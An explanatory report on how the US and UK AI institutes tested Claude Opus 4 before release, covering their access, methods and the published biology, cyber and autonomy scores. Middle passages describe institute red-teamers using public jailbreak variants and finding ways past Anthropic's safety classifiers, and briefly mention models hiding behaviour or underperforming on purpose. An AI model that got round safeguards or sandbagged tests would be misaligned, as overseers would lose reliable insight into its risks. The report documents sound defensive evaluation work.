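# Testing of Claude Opus 4 by the US and UK AI Institutes Before Release, as Reported in the Claude 4 System Card

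## What the system card says about the two institutes

The American company Anthropic released the large language model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. It also published a system card, the document in which a developer describes its safety tests and explains the decision to release. Section 7.5 of the *System Card* (2025, p. 122) reports that two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, jointly tested Claude Opus 4 before its release. They looked for potential catastrophic risks in three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cybersecurity; and "autonomous capabilities", roughly a model's ability to carry out long pieces of work, such as software engineering or AI research, without anyone directing it.

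This kind of work is called pre-deployment testing. Anthropic covers it in four sentences in section 7.5, which don't explain who the institutes are, why a company would show them an unreleased model, or what the "capabilities report" that Anthropic promises to send them is.

### The institutes and their access to models

The British government launched its institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. According to the paper, the institute is not a regulator, does not aim to label any system "safe", and is not responsible for release decisions. Section 7.5 is therefore not a seal of approval, at least from the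 British institute.

The UK AI Safety Institute also keeps the details of its tests confidential because, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), revealing them would invite manipulation. It aims to publish only a selection of its results, and holds back proprietary, sensitive or national-security material.

The American institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It is housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement-science agency of the Department of Commerce. On 29 August 2024 it announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum sets up a framework for the institute to receive access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The parties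 would also do joint research on measuring capabilities and risks and on reducing the risks. The institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart. The "joint" testing of Opus 4 probably stems from that plan, although Anthropic does not cite the memorandum in section 7.5.

None of this was compulsory. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. The Independent reported at the time that the Bletchley deal, under which the British institute would test new models before their launch, was also voluntary. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, expected that binding requirements would probably have to follow. The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless lists pre-deployment access to leading models among its resources, along with £66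 million of funding per financial year.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The card appeared after the British change but before the American one, so it refers to the UK AI *Security* Institute and the US AI *Safety* Institute. Anthropic abbreviates both to "AISI". The UK government announced its change on 14 February 2025 in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the institute to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said that its work would not change. The release also announces an agreement between the UK and Anthropic on using AI in public services and science. This is not a testing agreement, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the release that the company would keep working with the institute to evaluate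 AI capabilities.

On 3 June 2025, within weeks of the system card's release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new centre remains part of NIST and still works through voluntary agreements with developers. Lutnick presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations", but the centre's tasks still include testing, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those examples do not include autonomous capabilities, the third domain in the tests of Opus 4.

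The September 2025 revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) leaves all of this as it was in May. Its changelog lists an added footnote, some formatting fixes and corrected numbers for one coding evaluation. Section 7.5 still uses the name "US AI Safety Institute", three months after that name went out of use. The institute, now called CAISI, had the old name during the testing, so this is hardly an error.

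### The policy behind the passages

Section 7.5 is in the card's chapter on the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's own rules for how well it must protect a model based on what the model can do. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025 and was in force when the card appeared. In it, Anthropic promises not to train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk at an acceptable level.

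The safeguards come in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASL). Each tier combines deployment measures against misuse of the model with security measures against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. ASL-2 was the default for all of Anthropic's models up to that point. ASL-3 adds stricter measures against misuse and against theft by anyone without the resources of a state. Anthropic had not yet specified the measures for ASL-4.

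A model moves up a tier when it reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that Anthropic fixes in advance. The CBRN threshold for ASL-3, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic must show that a model is far enough below the threshold, and if it can't, it must act as though the model had crossed it. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution on this basis. The policy has no formal threshold for cybersecurity at any level, only a promise of ongoing assessment, so even an alarming cyber result from the institutes could not have crossed one.

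The evidence goes into a Capability Report, which contains the test procedures, the results and the case for a given safety level. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, use the report to decide on the safety level. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a say in Anthropic's governance, also receive it. For Opus 4, Anthropic included in the final report all the scores that any version of the model achieved during training, so that the decision would be based on the model at its most capable.

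Under the policy, findings from partner organisations and external evaluations "should" go into the final assessment "when available", which is not a firm requirement. Anthropic can deploy a model if its capabilities are far enough below the thresholds, or if the stronger safeguards are in place and a follow-up assessment has ruled out the need for the next tier. Neither condition depends on a government test. The policy does require the company to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needs more than ASL-2, but it does not name the entity, and notifying it does not mean inviting it to test the model.

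These terms reflect Anthropic's usage in May 2025. By version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, Anthropic still used the ASL labels for safeguards on existing models but no longer defined future tiers by lists of specific controls.

### What Anthropic states

Section 7.5 refers to "joint pre-deployment testing" and, in the next sentence, to "independent assessments". "Independent" probably means independent of Anthropic, because the section ends by distinguishing "these independent evaluations" from "our internal safety testing". It could also mean that the institutes coordinated their work but each reached its own judgement. If it means independent of Anthropic, how independent the institutes were of each other remains unclear. They may have run one shared set of tests, divided the domains between them, or worked in parallel and compared notes afterwards.

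In the same closing sentence, Anthropic credits the evaluations with "a more thorough understanding of potential risks before deployment". It gives no example to support this judgement.

A second passage, section 7.2.1, covers chemical weapons, where the institutes matter more than their four sentences in section 7.5 suggest. Anthropic runs no specific chemical evaluations of its own because it prioritizes biological risks. It has some safeguards against chemical misuse, and it informs its views through "chemical risk analysis" by the two institutes. In biology, cybersecurity and autonomy, the institutes' work supplemented Anthropic's own extensive testing, but in chemistry the company relied on evidence that it had not produced and did not include in the system card. It is unclear whether this analysis covered Opus 4, because the sentence about it is in the present tense and describes a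 general practice without mentioning the model. According to section 7.5, the institutes tested Opus 4 for CBRN risks, so it is reasonable to infer that they examined its chemical knowledge, but Anthropic does not say so explicitly.

It is unclear whether the institutes tested Opus 4 for radiological and nuclear risks. The term "CBRN" in section 7.5 would include them, but in section 7.2.2 Anthropic assigns them to the National Nuclear Security Administration of the US Department of Energy, its formal partner in this field since February 2024, and does not mention the institutes. Both governments single out chemical and biological weapons when they describe their institutes' work. The institutes' CBRN testing of Opus 4 may therefore have covered only chemical and biological risks, but this is a guess from the surrounding documents, and the card does not settle it.

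Anthropic explains in section 7.2 that some of its CBRN thresholds and results are too sensitive to publish, but that it shares its "complete assessment" with its "external red-teaming and pre-deployment evaluation partners". (Red-teaming means having experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour.) It does not name the partners there, but the institutes are almost certainly among the pre-deployment evaluation partners, since Anthropic calls their work pre-deployment testing. If so, they know the unpublished results. They may also know which specific CBRN capabilities worry Anthropic, because in the policy it mentions a confidential list of them that it plans to share with "organizations such as AI Safety Institutes".

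Early in the card, Anthropic reports that several "external red-teaming partners" found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The grouping in section 7.2 makes it doubtful that this remark came from the two institutes, because Anthropic lists red-teaming partners and pre-deployment evaluation partners separately.

In section 7.5, Anthropic promises that the institutes "will also receive" a minimally redacted copy of the capabilities report. The policy also uses the phrase "minimally redacted", for the version Anthropic undertakes to give a subset of its own staff, while ordinary staff get summaries. If the phrase means the same thing in both places, the institutes see about as much of the report as those selected employees and slightly less than the board. This is slightly at odds with section 7.2, which says partners get the "complete" assessment. Perhaps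 the institutes receive the CBRN part in full, and the redactions are elsewhere in the report.

The card says the institutes "will also receive" a copy of the report, so they had not yet received it when Anthropic wrote the card, though they had finished at least some of their testing. They therefore did that testing without the finished report, although Anthropic may have shown them other material. The September revision keeps the same wording, so the card never confirms that they received the copy.

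All these papers went from Anthropic to the institutes. Anthropic is vague about what the institutes sent back and when. It lists "third-party assessments", which is also the title of section 7.5, among the kinds of evidence behind its choice of safety level, so the institutes' work presumably counted for something. Anthropic does not explain how much the work counted, or whether the results came as a written report, a briefing or a table of scores.

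### What Anthropic leaves out

None of these passages gives a date for the testing or the length of time the institutes had the model. The testing at least began before the release in May 2025, and it probably took place that spring, since the model's training data run up to March. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Anthropic does report how long other testers spent. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte probed the models over three days, using variants with and without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Another expert spent two days on several "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training.

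The system card does not say whether the institutes tested one snapshot of Opus 4, several, or the final release candidate. This omission matters because an institute with a single snapshot could have missed the model's best performance in some domains. Anthropic tested many snapshots, taken at various points in training, and found that some did better on CBRN tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, so it pooled the scores from all of them.

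How to interpret the institutes' results also depends on whether they tested a model without safeguards, the version customers would get, or both. A model that refuses to answer scores badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, however much it knows, so the policy requires Anthropic's own capability tests to include models without safety mechanisms. Tests with the safeguards on measure how well the safeguards work.

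The system card also omits the tests themselves, the number of attempts, the pass marks and every finding. It doesn't include even a one-line verdict, such as a statement that the institutes agreed with the choice of ASL-3. (The two had published a joint report on an earlier Claude model in 2024.) The release doesn't show that the institutes were satisfied, because neither had a veto under the arrangements described above and the model could have been released whatever they found. Secrecy explains some of the omissions, since the British institute guards its methods and some CBRN results are dangerous to publish. It less clearly explains why the start date is missing.

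In section 7.5 Anthropic names only Opus 4, which suggests that the institutes did not test Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model. Anthropic does not state this in the section, though it does state elsewhere that it did not test Sonnet 4 in one of the cyber evaluations. The 2024 memorandum covers "major new models", a phrase that NIST does not define in its announcement. Whether the institutes tested Sonnet 4 matters most for chemistry, because Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own on either model. If the institutes examined only Opus 4, the chapter contains no chemical test of Sonnet 4.

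## How the institutes test a model, and with what access

Neither institute has published its procedure for testing Claude Opus 4. A likely procedure can be reconstructed from the institutes' 2024 report on an earlier Claude model and Anthropic's September 2025 account of the institutes' work on the safeguards around Opus 4. The reconstruction is least certain where it relies on the 2024 report alone, because the institutes had about half a year to change their methods before they tested Opus 4.

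### The 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (the institutes' abbreviations at the time) published a technical report, *Joint Pre-Deployment Test*, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released on 22 October.

In earlier joint testing, each institute ran its own tests, and the two teams worked together on the methods and on interpreting the findings. They most likely did the same for Opus 4, though neither Anthropic nor the institutes have confirmed this. It would explain how the testing could be "joint" and still produce the "independent assessments" described in section 7.5 of Anthropic's system card.

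Staff tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four steps. They first ran trial versions of the tests on a "development set" of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for anything that made the model seem weaker than it was. They then adjusted the prompts and software environments to fix these problems, ran the full set of tests, and reviewed the results and wrote their report. Anthropic received the initial findings before it released the model, and the public received them four weeks after the release.

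The trial runs matter because a model can fail a hacking task for reasons unrelated to hacking. The British team discovered after its full run that a Python tool was timing out and that the agent was mishandling a setting that held the target machine's name. Scores went up after the team fixed both problems. Ordinary users have months to find and fix such problems, so a tester who skips this step will probably underestimate what those users can get out of the model. The practice tasks must differ from the scored ones, because tuning the setup on the scored tasks would inflate the result.

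UK AISI does much of this work before it has the model, because developers often provide access only shortly before launch. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, describes designing the tests and drafting the report in advance, including the kind of headline statements the institute expects to make. If it kept to this practice in 2025, its tests for Opus 4 were largely ready before Anthropic handed over the model.

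### Four kinds of test

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a short overview of the same exercise, lists four techniques: question answering, agent tasks, qualitative probing by experts, and red teaming.

Question answering is the simplest method. The model answers a set of questions on a topic, and usually another model grades the answers, with a knowledgeable human checking the grades. The US institute tested biology this way, using five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly worse than human experts at planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and interpreting figures. It roughly matched them at reading tables, and slightly beat them at working with DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools.

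These are ordinary research skills. The American institute acknowledged that it had not tested knowledge of biological weapons, and suggested doing so in future work. The British institute also tested biology but withheld its findings, so only the American biology results are public.

In an agent task, the model has to carry out actions rather than answer a question. Testers connect it to a virtual computer, sealed off from real systems, and run a loop. In each round, the model receives the task description, a list of its tools and a record of everything it has done so far. It writes out some reasoning and proposes an action. The testers' software turns the proposal into a command, runs it, and adds the output to the record. The loop continues until the model succeeds or runs out of steps.

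Most of the cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a target system and find a hidden string of text. The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, and allowed up to 100 messages per attempt. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them written privately by outside and in-house experts. Private challenges are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

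For these challenges, both institutes reported Pass@10, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. This measure gives higher scores than an average over all attempts, but it suits the threat because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked and can try again if it didn't.

Expert probing is meant to find out how much human help a model needs. An automated score of zero doesn't show whether the model would have succeeded with one more hint or was nowhere near succeeding. The British team took three cyber tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed on its own and had a person give it hints or correct its work as it went along. The model got partway, often spotting a weakness or forming a sound plan, but it finished none of the tasks.

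In red teaming, machine-learning experts look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer malicious requests it would normally refuse. Both institutes succeeded. The American team used variants of publicly available jailbreaks to get answers to most of its harmful requests. The British team concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting such answers. Both teams noted that other companies' models had the same problem.

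UK AISI also uses a fifth method, the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies are slow, so the institute keeps them for serious cases. UK AISI said it was piloting a three-tier system. The first tier consists of light, automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, the institute moves to a standard tier, which involves more manual work and takes another week or two. It may then move to an elevated tier, which lasts several weeks and includes full expert red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. Other outside testers had found Opus 4 qualitatively different from earlier models, so UK AISI may well have tested it beyond the lightest tier, but there is no public evidence either way.

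### Reading the 2024 scores

The institutes compared the upgraded model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Not every test included all three comparison models.

| Institute | Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Cybench, 40 challenges (Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% |
| British | 29 cyber tasks at "technical non-expert" level (Pass@10) | 90% | 82% |
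| British | 14 cyber tasks at "apprentice" level (Pass@10) | 36% | 29% |
| American | Nine machine-learning problems, from 0% (starting solution) to 100% (best human result) | 57% | 48% |
| British | Software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% |
| British | General reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% |

On the British scale, an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The upgraded model seems to be ahead of its best rival on the British apprentice tasks, where it solved five against four, and behind on Cybench, the American cyber test, where it solved 13 against 14. Each gap is a single task, and the American institute described its gap as smaller than the measurement error.

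The institutes also deliberately tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models. This should make any dangerous advance in the new model easier to see, but it makes the comparison with OpenAI's models less fair. The approach is suited to judging whether a new model is a big step up from what people can already use, but is much less informative about how much harm the model could do. The institutes spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and warned that the scores might therefore understate what the model could achieve.

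The last three rows are probably the closest precedent for the "autonomous capabilities" part of the Opus 4 tests. The British institute also tested the model on two machine-learning tasks that take an expert an hour or more, and its success rate was 5%.

All these figures are now out of date. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the average success rate of current models on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A set of 14 apprentice tasks would hardly have been enough to test models that improve this fast, and the institutes wrote in 2024 that they would need harder ones. The tests for Opus 4 were therefore probably harder than those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even if the institutes followed the same steps.

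US AISI and UK AISI wrote that their results should not be taken as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release. They had tested a pre-deployment version, which could differ from the final one, in a narrow set of domains and during a "limited period of access". They did not say how long that period was, but US AISI probably had the model for a matter of weeks, since it had announced its agreement with Anthropic less than eight weeks before the release. Both institutes expected users to find better ways to use the model, and to get around its safeguards, after the release.

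### Testing the safeguards on Opus 4

A capability test measures what a model can do when nothing restricts it, while a safeguard test measures whether someone with bad intentions can get at those capabilities in the product. Refusals can hide what a model knows, but a successful jailbreak can also mislead testers, because some jailbreaks get past the safeguards but make the model less capable, leaving its answers of little use to an attacker. The British team checked for this in 2024 by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of hard but harmless science questions with and without one of the team's own jailbreaks. The model got 60.1% right with the jailbreak and 60.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely affected its accuracy.

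Safeguards mattered more for Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released under the stricter ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the most important of them, the "Constitutional Classifiers". These are separate language models that monitor users' messages and Opus 4's replies, and block a narrow range of harmful information as it appears. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses. At launch they covered only biological weapons, so no result from testing them would have had any bearing on cyber or autonomy risks.

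Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025) reports that each institute also tested several versions of these classifiers on "models like Claude Opus 4 and 4.1" before deployment, and that testing continued afterwards. (Opus 4.1 is a later version of Opus 4.) Anthropic does not date the individual rounds, so it is unclear how much of this work came before the release of Opus 4 in May.

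Anthropic is much more specific about access here than in the system card. It gave the institutes prototypes of its safeguards before they went live, and models at every level of protection, from none to full. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. They could also use helpful-only variants to judge how harmful an answer was. Anthropic supplied internal documents on the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses and the exact content they were meant to block. Testers could see the classifiers' scores live and tell how close an attack had come to getting through. At critical stages the teams were in touch every day.

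The testers found serious weaknesses, and Anthropic changed its safeguards in response.

Bypassing the safeguards under these conditions does not show that an ordinary criminal could do the same. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which appeared on the same day, describes similar access for the British institute, including prototypes, helpful-only variants and internal policy guidance. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI notes that real attackers would have none of these advantages, and that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without them. The same is presumably true of Anthropic's classifiers. Privileged access helps testers find flaws quickly, so their results are a poor basis for estimating how soon an outsider would find them.

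These details come from the companies, and the institutes' own confirmation is brief. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says both companies gave the institute "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the American institute's research and evaluations, done in partnership with the British one, with "concrete security improvements". Both statements refer readers to the companies' posts for specifics, and neither names Opus 4. They are good evidence that the collaboration took place and was extensive, but they don't independently confirm any particular finding or fix.

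Section 7.5 of the system card doesn't mention safeguard testing, so it probably refers only to tests of what Opus 4 could do. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published with the model in May, may cover the institutes' work on the classifiers. It says that "external partners" had tested near-final versions of the safeguards but doesn't name them, so the institutes may have been among them.

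The card does not say whether the institutes had a version of the model that would not refuse, but the September account offers some evidence. In it, Anthropic says that the helpful-only variants also allowed "capability benchmarking". Anthropic does not specifically connect these variants with the tests in section 7.5, but it would be odd to give the institutes unprotected models for one purpose and withhold them for the other.

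### How deep the access went

Outside testers usually get much less access. Most have "black-box" access, meaning they can send a model prompts and read its replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that even testers who see a model before launch rarely get it more than a few weeks ahead, and that the developer decides what they may see. It cites the two institutes' tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as examples of deeper access.

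Anthropic's list of the access it gave the institutes does not include "white-box" access, a higher level that lets testers examine a model's inner workings directly. This helps them detect hidden behaviour or deliberate underperformance. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that no external evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model by January 2026.

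The access Anthropic describes also falls slightly short of what the British institute had asked for in *Early lessons*. The institute wanted a helpful-only model, safeguards it could switch on and off, regular technical discussions, enough time, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts alone miss. Anthropic's account covers the helpful-only models, the varying levels of protection and the discussions, but does not mention fine-tuning or how long the institutes had before each release.

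In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that developers "frequently" give the American institute models with reduced or removed safeguards. It also said that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations and that its renegotiated agreements allow testing in classified settings.

British access has been less secure. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute can't compel a company to share a model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. The Trump administration had also asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release. It reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in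 *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

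## Results for Claude Opus 4 and the decision to release it

Neither institute has published findings from its pre-release tests of Opus 4. NIST's list of the US institute's announcements has an entry for the 2024 joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but none for Opus 4. The public results come from Anthropic's own tests, which are detailed for biology and cybersecurity, and from scores that the US institute published months after the release for a different purpose.

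### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Anthropic left chemical testing to the institutes, and nobody has published a chemical result for Opus 4. Anthropic also relies on an outside partner to assess radiological and nuclear risks. It therefore presents only evidence about biology for its conclusion that Opus 4 is far from the ASL-4 threshold for CBRN weapons.

That partner is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. It evaluates Anthropic's models but gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance", to protect sensitive nuclear information, so Anthropic may not know which nuclear questions Opus 4 answered well. Anthropic doesn't publish the results it receives but uses them to develop safeguards with the NNSA.

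One of those safeguards is public. In a later post, Anthropic described a classifier, built with the NNSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories, that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It was 96% accurate in preliminary testing, and Anthropic now runs it on Claude's traffic. That figure measures the filter and has no bearing on how much Opus 4 knows about nuclear weapons. (The post dates the start of the partnership to "last April", while the card gives February 2024.)

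### Biological weapons

The main biological test was a controlled trial. Anthropic recruited groups of eight to ten people through SepalAI and Mercor and gave them up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. A second group could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, and a third had Sonnet 4. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

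The control group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic divides the second score by the first to get the uplift, which was 2.53 times. The Sonnet 4 group scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times.

In its threat analysis, Anthropic set the acceptable limit at an uplift of 2.8 times and the start of "significant additional risk" at 5 times. Opus 4 was slightly below the acceptable limit. With the control group at 25%, an uplift of 2.8 times corresponds to a score of 70%, which is well within the margin of error around the 63% scored with Opus 4. Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

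The lower threshold was the one that mattered in practice. The upper threshold required a fivefold uplift, but the unassisted group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic gives "raw uplift ≥ 0.8" as an alternative but does not define it. If it means the assisted group's score, 80% would have been enough, but if it means the gap between the groups, it was also out of reach, because the gap could not exceed 75 points.

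The 63% is also limited evidence of what participants could do in practice, because every participant's plan contained critical failures and the trial was a written exercise. Anthropic calls such trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and hands-on skill.

Several other biological tests had numerical scores:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
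|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 (best of five attempts) | Below 0.5 rules out ASL-3, above 0.8 indicates it | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2 (Pass@5) | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Bioweapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Creative biology (mean score) | None; the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

In the virology tasks, the models worked as agents through long processes related to acquiring a pathogen. Opus 4 crossed the upper threshold on one task and scored between the two thresholds on the other. Sonnet 4 scored between the thresholds on both, which calls for further evaluation under Anthropic's own scheme. Anthropic accurately says that Sonnet 4 remained below the upper threshold, but does not mention that further evaluation was called for.

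The results on the knowledge questions were more reassuring, though Anthropic considers their human grading unreliable. No model passed a test of whether it could design DNA that would both work and get past suppliers' screening. Every model beat the expert average on a multiple-choice virology test, but Sonnet 3.7 had already done so, and Anthropic could no longer learn much from the test.

Anthropic also tested Opus 4 on four question sets from LAB-Bench, which the American institute had used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline at working with DNA and protein sequences, planning DNA cloning, and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The older model had fallen clearly short on the last two. Opus 4 was still well below the baseline at interpreting figures. The two testers used different setups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests considerable progress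 in ordinary laboratory knowledge within about seven months.

In three days of probing, Deloitte's biosecurity staff saw "substantially increased risk" in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Deloitte also graded the trial, wrote the knowledge questions and helped develop the virology tasks, so these results are less independent of one another than they appear when listed as separate tests.

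The evidence against ASL-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes, was stronger. The expert who spent two days on this question found Opus 4 about as capable as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 was clearly below the level Anthropic set for ruling out the risk on four of six computational biology tasks.

### Cybersecurity and autonomy

Anthropic tested hacking ability mostly with capture-the-flag challenges, counting a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts (Pass@30). It published scores in five categories: web applications, cryptography, attacks on insecure software, reverse engineering and networks. The scores add up to 31 of 58 challenges for Opus 4 and 25 for Sonnet 4. Opus 4 solved 23 of the 29 easy challenges, which take an expert less than an hour and a half, but only 5 of 15 medium ones and 3 of 14 hard ones.

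For catastrophic risk, Anthropic pays most attention to attacks across whole networks. Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, and Anthropic says no Claude model had solved one unassisted before this round of testing. Anthropic also tested Opus 4 on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, with software designed to help a model coordinate an attack. It calls this the most realistic of its cyber tests but gives no numbers, saying only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7.

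Anthropic concluded that neither new model showed "catastrophically risky capabilities" in cybersecurity. Its policy has no formal cyber threshold, so it judged the results as a whole.

A model reaches the ASL-4 threshold for autonomy if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Four staff members each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own research tasks, and none thought it could replace a junior researcher. Opus 4 scored 0.355 on a set of automated research tasks, compared with 0.440 for Sonnet 3.7. Any score below 0.6 counted as evidence against ASL-4. Anthropic suspects that part of the drop came from prompts tuned for the older model, which is the kind of problem the institutes' trial runs are meant to catch.

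Opus 4 crossed one lower threshold, on a task that involved finding near-duplicate lines in a large file. It succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (about 33%), above Anthropic's limit of 20%. It solved an average of 16.6 of the 42 hardest usable problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, which was below Anthropic's threshold of 50%.

### The scores CAISI published

On 30 September 2025, CAISI announced an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Opus 4 was one of four American models it tested for comparison. In December, CAISI included Opus 4 again in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with these scores:

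| Benchmark (% solved) | Opus 4 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 46.9 | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | 66.7 | 65.6 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 66.7 | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 |

CAISI did not present these as results of the pre-release testing, and nothing links them to it. They are a yardstick for Chinese models. As MeriTalk reported, CAISI warned in the DeepSeek evaluation that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including a model was no endorsement. (By late 2026, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, CAISI had yet another name.)

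Cybench is the only cyber benchmark on which both Anthropic and CAISI published a score for Opus 4. Anthropic reports that Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 challenges, or 56%, with one of the 40 skipped for technical and time reasons. CAISI reports a score of 46.9%. The two scores measure different things, so CAISI's lower score does not mean that it found the model less capable than Anthropic did.

Anthropic's figure is Pass@30, while CAISI's is almost certainly an average over attempts. CAISI's figure can't be the share of challenges solved, because 46.9% of 40 challenges is 18.76, which isn't a whole number. Four attempts at each challenge would fit, since 75 successes in 160 attempts is 46.9%.

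The two measures differ most on challenges that a model solves only occasionally. If a model has probability *p* of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^30. This is about 96% when *p* is 10%, and still about 45% when *p* is 2%. A challenge with *p* at 10% therefore adds about 0.96 to the expected Pass@30 count, but only 0.1 to an average.

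Given this, the two scores are surprisingly close. If both had come from the same runs, Opus 4 would have succeeded on about 85% of its attempts at the challenges it could solve at all, and on none of its attempts at the rest. Models' success rates rarely split so sharply between challenges. It's more likely that the setups differed and that the model performed better per attempt in CAISI's, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

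Results in these tests depend heavily on the setup. The UK AI Security Institute found that a model's success rate on cyber tasks rises by about the same number of percentage points each time its token budget, the amount of text it may process and produce per attempt, doubles. CAISI noted in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that the SWE-bench Verified scores it measures tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets.

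The 46.9% on Cybench also isn't directly comparable to the 32.5% that the American institute reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The older score was Pass@10, a more generous measure, so the improvement was probably larger than the 14-point difference between the scores.

In the public version of CVE-Bench (*CVE-Bench*, 2025), a model has to exploit 40 publicly catalogued flaws in web applications, all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. CAISI uses a private version that combines some of these tasks with others of its own. An automated program checks whether the model has produced a specified effect on the target server, but this check turned out to have gaps.

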